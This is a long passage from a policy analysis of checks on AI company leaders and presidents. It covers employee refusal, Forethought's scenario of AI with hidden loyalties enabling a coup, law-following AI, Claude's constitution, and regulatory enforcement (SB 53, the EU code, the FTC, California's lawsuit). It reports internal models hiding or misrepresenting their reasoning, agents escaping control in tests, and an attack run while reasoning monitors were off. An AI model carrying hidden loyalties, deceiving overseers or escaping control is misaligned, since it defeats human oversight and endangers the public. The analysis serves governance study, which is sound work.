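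When Caputo wrote, the Supreme Court was already moving against independent agencies. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Federal Trade Commission no longer works as he described, though the Federal Reserve is still protected.

The ruling does not bind companies, and the majority's argument about accountability is weaker for them because the public never voted for Altman or Amodei. But the case shows that such protection can be lost. The commissioners' protection survived for decades because courts were willing to enforce a statute against the President. A safety group's protection would start with a board resolution, which the same board could repeal at its next meeting.

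## Staff who can refuse, and AI that replaces them

Staff are also a check on the head of any large organisation, even when no office or board resolution gives them that role. The head depends on many people to carry out her decisions, and they can refuse, work slowly or tell outsiders.

Dropping the case against Eric Adams took only one willing prosecutor. A secret programme to spy on political opponents is harder to arrange because it needs engineers, analysts, lawyers and supervisors to cooperate at the same time. If each of them independently has a 5% chance of refusing and exposing the plan, the chance that everyone cooperates falls quickly as the number of people grows.

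| People the plan needs | Chance that all of them go along |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 50 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.6% |

These figures are illustrative, and colleagues who think alike are more likely to all go along than the table suggests. But a head who can use AI to do the work of 100 people with only 10 has far less to fear from her staff.

### Acting without accomplices

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could let a very small group, or one person, seize a country. The argument runs as follows:

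1. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate.
2. AI that outperforms top experts, combined with robots, could replace these people. A leader has to earn human loyalty, but developers could train AI to obey one person.
3. The chief executive of an AI company could order its AI to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of systems. Each generation could pass it on, until governments and armies were using such systems without knowing it.
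4. He could also keep the strongest AI to himself, perhaps citing security, and use it for hacking, weapons design and political strategy.
5. He could then take power without wide support. Strikes would achieve little, because AI could do the strikers' work.

Someone attempting a coup wouldn't need to control a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

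Forethought does not expect AI to obey leaders blindly by default, since many people will want it to follow the law. In one of its scenarios, a company's management replaces senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but management argues that these would harm productivity. The system will therefore carry out unethical orders if they are legal, which could include hiding a loyalty in its successor. When Forethought published the report, hiding a loyalty without being caught would have been very difficult, because it took a lot of technical work and colleagues would probably have noticed, but automated research would remove those colleagues.

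The full argument depends on AI well beyond what existed in April 2025, and most of its military routes to power require armies to rely on autonomous weapons. A would-be dictator would also have to trust that his AI was loyal, which is a large assumption while training methods remain unreliable. The claim about companies depends on much less. A chief executive with no plan to seize power may replace staff simply because AI is cheaper, and accidentally remove the check that came from their ability to refuse.

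### The unitary artificial executive

For the presidency, less advanced technology might be enough. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that the real limits on presidential control have always been practical:

1. Under the unitary executive theory, the President may direct everyone in the executive branch. But he can't follow what nearly three million employees are doing, and has time for perhaps 20 or 30 major issues.
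2. Employees decide the rest. They can delay, misread instructions or simply not know what he wants.
3. AI can read their emails and memos. Rozenshtein says that in 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used a Meta model to sort replies to an email offering employees deferred resignation. Similar tools could search for dissent.
4. The White House could train a model on the President's speeches, orders and social media posts, and require agencies to check every memo against his predicted wishes.
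5. The President would then have an "opinion" on wetlands permits or organic food labels without ever having thought about them.

AI could also let the President do more with this control. Agencies now enforce many laws selectively because they lack staff. Rozenshtein imagines a system that finds everyone who has overstayed a visa and starts a case against each one. Congress often set harsh penalties on the assumption that officials would overlook minor violations.

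Bernstein and Rodríguez's interviews support his starting point, because they suggest that no White House has the staff or attention to control many subjects closely. AI could make that attention much easier to supply.

But if the President has no view on coal dust in mines, the model's answer is a guess rather than his preference, and whoever chose its training data may have more influence over that answer than he does. This weakens the claim that such a system would make government more accountable, because voters would be judging him on decisions he never made. Telling officials what he wants also doesn't force them to do it. The system becomes more powerful when he can dismiss officials who don't comply, as he now can in more posts than before.

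Replacing officials with AI would go further than monitoring them. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* points out that officials have reasons to resist: they have moral commitments and may face prosecution under a later president. AI systems would have neither reason unless the law required developers to build in some equivalent. Engineers would also design them to keep government secrets, so they wouldn't leak.

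### A model in the Oval Office

In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, a response to Rozenshtein, army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) expects the bigger change to come from information flowing up to the President. DiNapoli describes a single model in the Oval Office that draws on classified data through separate AI agents, perhaps one each for State, Defense and the Treasury. A president could consult it in an emergency like the Cuban missile crisis.

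Few laws would limit how a president used AI in government. Most restrictions come from executive orders and agency directives, which a president need not follow. DiNapoli identifies some remaining limits, including constitutional privacy rights, record-keeping law and any conditions Congress attaches to funding. Courts might also hold that a president must make certain decisions himself.

Katyal wanted the State and Defense Departments to argue in front of the President. AI agents could imitate the argument, but if they all ran on the same model, they would tend to make the same mistakes. They also couldn't resign or testify to Congress, so a president who relied on them would never face the kind of resignation threat that changed Bush's mind in 2004. DiNapoli himself warns that a model that tends to flatter could create a dangerous echo chamber.

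### AI that refuses illegal orders

One remedy is to build the refusal into the AI. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes that the law require AI agents in high-stakes roles, such as government, to refuse illegal actions no matter who orders them. It calls agents without this limit "AI henchmen".

Their example is a prisoner who will lose his sight unless he takes medicine every day. A warden who wants to punish him forges a doctor's note telling the pharmacist to stop the medicine, and the prisoner's eyes are permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue a human warden for violating his constitutional rights, but he could not sue an AI warden, because it isn't a legal person. The state may also be immune. The threat of being sued or jailed would not deter the AI either. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore bar AI from such jobs unless its developers could show that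 it rigorously follows the law.

Older proposals of this kind required programmers to translate laws into code. Current models can read statutes and court decisions directly, which makes the idea more practical, but it is still hard to decide whose reading of the law the AI should follow. Executive Order 14215 already binds employees to the legal interpretations of the President and the Attorney General. If AI agents had to accept those too, an opinion like the 2002 one permitting harsh interrogation would remove their reason to refuse. But if they relied on their own legal judgement, they could block an elected government whenever they misread a statute.

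The law also doesn't cover everything. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that some actions are harmless when people do them but harmful when AI does them at superhuman speed or scale. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) also warns that without a reliable way to verify compliance, developers may reward AI that only appears to obey the law.

### Who decides what the AI refuses

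Anthropic's approach is broader than legal compliance. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, it asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks. In the most flagrant cases, this rule has no exceptions.

A hundred copies of one model, however, share the same training, so they may all make the same decision. If that training gives a 5% chance of refusal and the copies decide alike, the chance that all 100 go along is 95%, compared with 0.6% for 100 people who decide independently. Shared training could also make the check stronger. If Anthropic made refusal 99% reliable, a plotter would have only a 1% chance of success, which is lower than with the 50 independent people in the table. In both cases, the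 check depends on one training process and the people who control it.

Claude is also meant to resist in fewer ways than a human employee might. Anthropic allows it to object openly and decline, but does not want it to secretly work slowly, and tells it to prefer raising concerns over drastic action. These limits are sensible because nobody can yet verify an AI system's values, and one that sabotaged orders it disliked would be dangerous if its values were bad. But staff who can only refuse are a weaker check on the head of an agency or company.

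On questions of safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say over Claude. If a group inside the company tried to bypass those processes, Claude should stop treating the group's instructions as legitimate. This could help against a rogue manager, but it would help less against a chief executive who controlled the official processes, since he could have Claude's constitution rewritten and a new model trained on it. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic doesn't say who has to approve changes, though he thinks it is too early to make changes difficult.

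A head may not need to change the rules. According to Forethought, employees at AI companies have had access to "helpful-only" models, which have few safeguards. The law professor Gilad Abiri writes in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026) that Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-purpose models. Anthropic confirmed to TIME that it wouldn't necessarily train the models it supplies to the US military on the same constitution.

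The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department in early 2026 was over the terms of a contract. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department designated the company a supply-chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns. Still, one company's refusal, like one prosecutor's, achieves little if another will take its place.

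Abiri thinks public institutions should decide what AI refuses. He cites a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and a partner asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a model. The resulting set overlapped with the company's own principles by only about half. Public control would make the choice more legitimate, but it would also let a government that wanted obedient AI try to remove the refusals by law.

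### Faster checkers and a more responsive government

AI could strengthen the people who check the head as well as the head. One question in Lawfare's research agenda is whether government AI could report automatically to congressional committees or comply automatically with court orders. Another is whether AI tools could help inspectors general and judges act before harm is done. O'Keefe and colleagues expect people to need trusted AI to supervise other AI, whose actions they won't be able to judge unaided.

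These tools would mainly help overseers find out about problems in time to act. They need access to the systems they monitor, which the organization's head may refuse, and Forethought warns that outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company they audit. The tools also can't make a legislature want to act, and legislative inaction was the problem Katyal started from.

There are also good reasons to welcome some of the change. Rozenshtein, who calls himself the furthest thing from an AI sceptic, expects faster services, better compliance and less bias. If, as Kagan argues, presidential control makes government more responsive, a bureaucracy that carries out lawful policies promptly is an improvement. For example, a president elected to shorten the wait for disability benefits could change the procedure in every office within days.

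Law-following AI is partly an attempt to get this benefit without the danger, because it would not obstruct lawful orders but would still refuse illegal ones. How well that works depends on how many serious abuses are clearly illegal at the time. Rozenshtein suspects that bureaucratic friction protects against tyranny in ways that legal rules do not. Human officials also resist lawful but foolish orders, and sometimes good ones.

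### What developers' staff can do today

AI developers still depend on staff who have unusual bargaining power. In early 2025, a venture capitalist writing for the think tank Brookings quoted an AI expert's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number had since grown, but some researchers were earning $5 million or more a year. Brookings' *Researchers United?* argues that this scarcity gives AI staff more influence than workers at other technology companies have.

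Objecting is less risky for career officials because they have tenure, and for AI researchers because they have other job offers. But an official with tenure can object and stay, while a researcher who leaves can no longer see what the company is doing, and the company may replace her with someone less worried. Fortune (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and said publicly that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". His resignation drew attention to the risk, but there is no sign that it stopped any work.

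Owning shares can discourage employees from objecting, but it can also help them afford to object. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing potentially record-breaking share offerings in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), and Anthropic has since gone public. If an employee owns $5 million of shares, and a public warning has a 20% chance of cutting their price by 10%, she expects to lose $100,000 by speaking. Her colleagues may resent her because they lose money too. But once she can sell the shares, she can afford to lose her job. Equity therefore discourages objections most strongly while employees are still waiting to receive or sell it. Contracts can also discourage objections. In 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns,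 the South China Morning Post reported.

Staff are stronger when they act together, but what they ask for matters. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to support an international system that could slow AI development (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed, according to Fortune (2026), and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The petition is good evidence that many insiders are worried, but it doesn't show that staff can restrain their leaders, because the leaders agreed with it.

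TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies signed "We Will Not Be Divided," which urged their employers to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI. The letter did not stop OpenAI from making its deal. The OpenAI staff letter of 2023 was more effective, but its signers threatened to leave, had another employer ready to hire them, and wanted their chief executive back.

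### Employees who doubt their own models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on November 24 that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates spoke to Mills. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

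OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the start of a recent model's training to improve security.

Two dozen sources can't establish what most employees think, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. But the report suggests that staff meet two of the five conditions, because they know about the danger early and may disagree with management. Their objections lack force. Mills describes debates and fears, but no case in which employees refused to work on a model until management changed its plans.

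The companies could make this worse if they kept their strongest models for internal use, an option under discussion. Customers and outside researchers could not then find problems, and employees would be almost the only witnesses. Anthropic's spokesperson made the related point that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

### When AI does the work

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. In August, Anthropic described a system called Model 2, which its staff used heavily for coding, for generating data and for autonomous tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that the company had no plans to release it.

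AI writing 80% of the code does not mean that staff have lost 80% of their power. People still choose what to build and judge whether it works, and if nobody else can do that, a walkout stops everything. Their power may even grow for a while, because losing a researcher who directs many AI agents does more damage. Staff lose power when the company can carry on without them. A chief executive has to negotiate if a walkout would halt 90% of progress, but can wait if it would halt only 10%.

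Staff could lose knowledge of their company's strongest models before they lose their jobs. Forethought expects companies to restrict access to their most dangerous models, even for employees, while senior leaders may be able to demand full, unmonitored access. An employee who has never used the strongest model can't warn anyone about it, even if her job is secure.

While researchers still have bargaining power, they could use it to win protections that would outlast it. The Brookings article suggests that staff could elect a member of the company's board or form a works council, a body that represents employees in discussions with management. But once AI can do their jobs, employees could no longer defend such a body by threatening to leave, so someone outside the company would have to enforce the body's rights.

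## Outside enforcement of a developer's internal rules

A developer's safety rules bind its chief executive only if someone he does not command can make him follow them. Several public bodies now have some power to do that, in part through SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

| Enforcer | Legal hook | What it can see | How fast it can act | What it can order |
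|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Charity law and OpenAI's 2025 commitments | Notices of major changes, regular meetings, documents it subpoenas | Before a change of control, otherwise in months | Compliance, through a court |
| California's attorney general, under SB 53 | The developer's own published framework | Published reports and incident reports | Months | Fines of up to $1 million per violation, through a court |
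| European Commission | The EU's AI Act | Safety frameworks, model reports, incident reports, the model itself | Days to hear of an incident, probably months to act | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or a model's withdrawal from the EU market |
| Securities regulator and investors | Liability for misleading statements | Company filings, and internal documents once a case begins | Weeks before a share sale, years after it | A halt to the share sale, penalties, damages |
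| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Ban on unfair or deceptive business practices | Documents and testimony it demands | Months | Changes in business practice, with fines mainly for breaking an earlier order |

### OpenAI's promises to two states

California and Delaware could bargain with OpenAI in 2025 because a charity controls it. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's non-profits, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). No charity controls Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI, so neither attorney general has the same power over them.

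The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) preserves the OpenAI Foundation's power over the company's board and lets the state monitor the company in several ways. Senior staff must be available to meet state officials every quarter. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or a weakening of its special shares. The state can hire experts to review the plan at the Foundation's expense. Disputes go to a San Francisco court. The agreement contains no penalties, but neither side can end it alone.

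Three weeks' notice is useful for a corporate deal, which takes months to arrange. The agreement has no similar deadline for telling the state about a dangerous model.

It also requires a contract that gives the Foundation's safety committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders don't know which decisions it covers. The best evidence that the committee has some influence, cited in Not For Private Gain, is its chair Zico Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said that the committee had formally requested two model delays and caused others by asking for more information, and that nobody had pushed back. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show what would happen if Altman pushed back. The committee's members are part-time, and the campaign found no public evidence that they have their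 own staff.

### SB 53 and the choice of rules

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their frameworks must cover catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

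The definition of a critical incident is narrow. It mostly concerns death, injury or catastrophe, but it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. An attack that damages only computers might not qualify.

The law also bans retaliation against employees responsible for these risks who report a serious danger to the authorities.

The main weakness is that the developer writes the rules the state enforces. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the European code. Not For Private Gain considers it a weaker version of the *Preparedness Framework*. The older document requires OpenAI to stop developing a model further once it reaches a critical level of capability. The newer one omits this requirement, applies largely to models that OpenAI deploys externally, and lets the company decide whether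 to seek outside advice. OpenAI can be fined under SB 53 for breaking the newer document, so it has kept its stricter promises mostly where the state cannot enforce them.

Other developers have the same incentive, because each extra promise gives the state another reason to fine them. The fines are also small. If a delay would cost a developer $100 million in sales, even a guaranteed fine of $1 million would not persuade it to wait, though bad publicity might.

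### The European code

The EU's AI Act applies to powerful models that developers place on the European market. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

The safety chapter comes closer than SB 53 to prescribing an internal separation of powers. Developers must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, managing it, monitoring it and checking that these arrangements work, similar to a bank's three lines of defence. One example in the code is a chief risk officer who does not also run research or product development. Staff who assess risks should be independent enough to do so without bias, and the developer should not retaliate against those who report problems to the authorities.

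But unlike the OCC's standards for large American banks, the code doesn't require a board to approve the risk officer's dismissal. An officer can therefore have the right job description and still depend on the chief executive to keep the job.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers and demand information or access to a model. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, a far stronger deterrent than the maximum fine under SB 53. The Commission can also restrict sales of a model, but this is less of a deterrent if the developer never meant to sell it.

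### Statements to investors

Securities law is meant to protect investors, but it can also make a developer liable over its safety policy. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a material misstatement in the company's registration statement, usually without proving that the company meant to mislead them.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than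 what it had observed in current ones.

Calling this a forecast gives Anthropic only limited protection. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that even a sincere opinion can mislead investors if the company omits important facts about the basis for that opinion. The protection Congress created for forecasts does not cover initial public offerings.

These rules reward candour rather than safety. A developer can comply by truthfully announcing that it has crossed a danger threshold and intends to continue. Investors can recover damages only if they lose money, and news of faster progress may raise the share price. The regulator can delay a share sale until the company corrects its disclosures, but it has no power to slow the research.

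### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company over the July attack on Hugging Face. He relied on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance.

OpenAI has admitted many of the basic facts. It acknowledged the break-in in an August report, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), and Hugging Face said the attackers had accessed five customer datasets. Not For Private Gain gives further details from OpenAI's own accounts. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on those tests.

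Other claims remain allegations:

- The attack was "entirely foreseeable", as Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, quotes the state's position.
- OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices.
- OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly.
- Its conduct endangers the public enough to count as a nuisance.

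*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it has been open about the incident and that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major developer has identified. The admitted facts show that staff missed warnings, but a court still has to decide whether that was unlawful.

If the figure of 80 is right, investigators learned of more than 50 incidents that the public did not know about. That gives them an advantage over enforcers who rely on what a company chooses to publish.

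The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the total would be only $400,000. If it instead counted one violation for each of a million misled Californians, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and the court to order changes in its practices. Such an order could directly change how OpenAI tests models before release, which a fine would influence only indirectly.

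Bonta sued 118 days after OpenAI disclosed the attack and 47 days after serving a subpoena. That is quick for a complex case, but in the meantime OpenAI paused and resumed training twice and launched Astra, a more capable model.

### The FTC's demands

The FTC has confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. On October 14 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long, according to an unnamed source cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that on October 26 the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. These demands are requests for evidence, not findings that either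 company broke the law.

A developer that promises careful testing and doesn't do it may be deceiving its customers, which gives the FTC a way to enforce voluntary promises. A company can reduce this risk by promising less, as it can under SB 53. The FTC can also challenge unfair practices even without a false statement, but it must then show that the practice substantially harms consumers, that they could not reasonably avoid the harm, and that the benefits do not outweigh it.

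### Reviewers who need permission

Anthropic has let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, see evidence that courts and agencies would normally get much later, if at all, on terms that have changed over time. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had too few participants. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined a different subject using only the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

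The November assessment went much deeper. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

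In its August report, Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was still below a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version allowed that it might be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's main indicators and thought "about two" would have been more informative. A reader told only that the figure was below two would probably imagine something much lower. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

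Five days after METR published these findings, Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold. METR's work may have influenced that decision, but Anthropic had already warned that it might meet the threshold soon.

Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers accelerate. This is a serious reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the danger METR was studying. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement about a number that is hard to estimate. METR's benchmark analysis alone gives values from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the assumptions.

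A government examiner could read the same evidence and act on it without publishing it. Dario Amodei has compared evaluators such as METR with the supervisors who work inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison because METR has social ties to developers' staff, METR has too few people, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has published findings that Anthropic had reason to dislike, which weakens the first objection. The last objection is right, because a bank cannot send its examiner away, but Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

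METR therefore nearly meets two of the five conditions, knowledge in time and a view of its own. Its objections have an effect only if someone else acts on them. A regulator with subpoena power could help by demanding the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

### When the enforcer needs the developer

An enforcer may have its own reasons to want a developer to succeed. In its agreement with OpenAI, California recorded that the company generates thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year for the state's economy. OpenAI also promised to keep its headquarters there. California still sued a year later, so an economic interest does not always prevent enforcement.

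The federal government could have much more money at stake. OpenAI has proposed that AI companies give the Trump administration 5% of their equity, according to Not For Private Gain. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in the company is worth close to $200 billion, so a 5% stake would be worth about $38 billion. If a safety order reduced the company's value by a tenth, the government would lose about $3.8 billion by enforcing it.

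Dependence on a developer's technology could be harder to escape. A government that uses one company's models to defend its networks cannot easily order the company to switch them off. Even METR used Anthropic's models, free of charge, for much of the data analysis in one review. That was a minor convenience, but an agency that could not read a developer's records without the developer's AI would depend on the company it was investigating.

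Some enforcers may want a developer to abandon its rules, as the Defense Department did in its contract dispute with Anthropic. A president who shared that aim could press the FTC to pursue developers that refused to loosen their limits and to leave cooperative ones alone. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can probably dismiss commissioners who resist. There is no evidence that such pressure explains the current investigation.

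Having several enforcers makes this harder. California's attorney general answers to the state's voters, and the European Commission has little reason to help an American president gain power. But the federal government can try to weaken the states, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge their AI laws.

Most of these enforcers' power also depends on the developer selling something. If it keeps its best model for internal use, Europe has less to withdraw from the market and the FTC has fewer customers to protect. SB 53 still covers internal use, but its fines are small. The national government can stop such a developer by force, and it could also take the model for itself.

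## Designs for a single AGI project

If the US government took over frontier AI development, it would control the model and employ the people who check how it uses the model. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) sets out the internal checks such a project would need. She takes no position on whether the government should take over development. She interviewed specialists in AI safety and governance, and borrowed ideas from nuclear regulation, aviation and car factories.

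### The board and its checkpoints

In her design, Congress passes an act that lets a civilian-led board of technical experts permit or forbid the project's most dangerous steps. Staff must present a safety case, and the board must approve it by a supermajority, at four points:

1. Before pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from data.
2. After pre-training, before staff start shaping the model's behaviour.
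3. Before anyone uses the model inside the project. The board can approve some uses and refuse others.
4. Before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power.

If staff cannot make the case, the project stops there, even if only because nobody yet knows how to make it. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks this will probably happen with very advanced models, so she expects pauses.

Her main model for appointing the board is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons sites. The President nominates its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can come from one party. The Energy Department must respond to the Safety Board's recommendations but can reject them. She wants her board's decisions to be binding, like those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

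Finding the experts could be hard. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, so she would choose members for their knowledge of those risks. Critics could reply that people who specialize in catastrophic risks are likely to overestimate them.

A separate risk-monitoring team would estimate the probability of each serious harm at every checkpoint and forecast the risk several steps ahead. It would not decide what to do about the risk. A 1983 National Research Council report on hazardous chemicals warned that mixing estimation with decision-making can distort the estimates, but it did not recommend separate staffs, because they might then talk to each other less. Hastings-Woodhouse would separate them and hold frequent joint meetings. The team would have no established method to work with, and experts' estimates of the chance of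 an AI catastrophe differ enormously.

### Pauses and dissent

Any technical employee, however junior, could halt a training run if she suspected an extreme and imminent danger. She would need only one other person, a designated contact whom she would call. Senior staff would take turns as the contact and avoid the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Within about an hour, the employee might have to justify the pause to the compliance and risk-monitoring teams. A credible threat would be reported to the board and a senior government official within several more hours, and the board would decide when to resume. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this with Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can pull a cord to stop production.

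For urgent warnings, she suggests copying CRITIC, an American system for intelligence alerts. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time these alerts took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

Less urgent objections, such as a complaint about a flawed test, would go through a process modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's. Three people with relevant expertise, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, would review the objection. Someone else could present it to keep the employee anonymous, and she could appeal. This process is meant to settle the technical question, whereas the State Department's Dissent Channel guarantees only a reply.

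### Forethought's advice

Hastings-Woodhouse largely leaves aside the danger that the project's leaders misuse a safe model. Forethought, which focuses on that danger, would avoid a single project unless one is needed to reduce other risks. Without a rival of similar ability, nobody outside the project could reliably check its models for hidden loyalties, and one flaw could affect every government system that used them. Forethought accepts that a single project might ease the race between developers, invest more in safety and protect its models better from theft.

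If a government centralises AGI development anyway, Forethought recommends sharing access to the models. Several companies could adapt and sell systems that the project trains. Employees and auditors would get the project's tools for AI research, so that they would have the means to detect any secret loyalty built into a model. People who protect critical computer systems would get its hacking tools before wider release. Models that give strategic advice would go to many groups, including all political parties.

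Authority should also be spread out. The most serious decisions could require approval from several officials, or even from the legislature. Legislative committees, courts and ideally allied governments would oversee the project. The project would tell outsiders what its models can do, what rules they follow and how it uses its computing power.

Wider access makes theft easier, so Forethought proposes letting only trusted outsiders use dangerous capabilities and having several bodies monitor that use. It also suggests requiring the legislature to approve removals from top posts. This would probably be unconstitutional in the United States under *Myers*, though the Senate can still vote on appointments.

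### A board in the executive branch

After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the President could probably dismiss a board that blocked a training run. Telling an executive project what it may do looks even closer to the "general administrative control" that the Supreme Court reserved for the President than the Federal Trade Commission's regulation of private businesses does. The board's defenders could argue that the same difference favors them, because the board restrains the government's own project. Members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already risk dismissal. President Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025 without giving a cause.

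Congress could make the board advisory. In *Slaughter*, the Court distinguished executive power from powers "of an investigative and informative nature" that help Congress legislate. A board that only inspected the project and reported to Congress would therefore have a better chance of keeping its protection from dismissal. Its reports should go out automatically, so that nobody in the project can withhold them. But an advisory board would have no veto, and Congress might ignore its reports.

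Setting up an AGI project as a government corporation may not protect its board from removal by the President. Congress set up the US Institute of Peace as a nonprofit corporation, but the D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, treated it as part of the government. The court found that the institute exercised substantial executive power and concluded that its board's protection from removal was probably unconstitutional.

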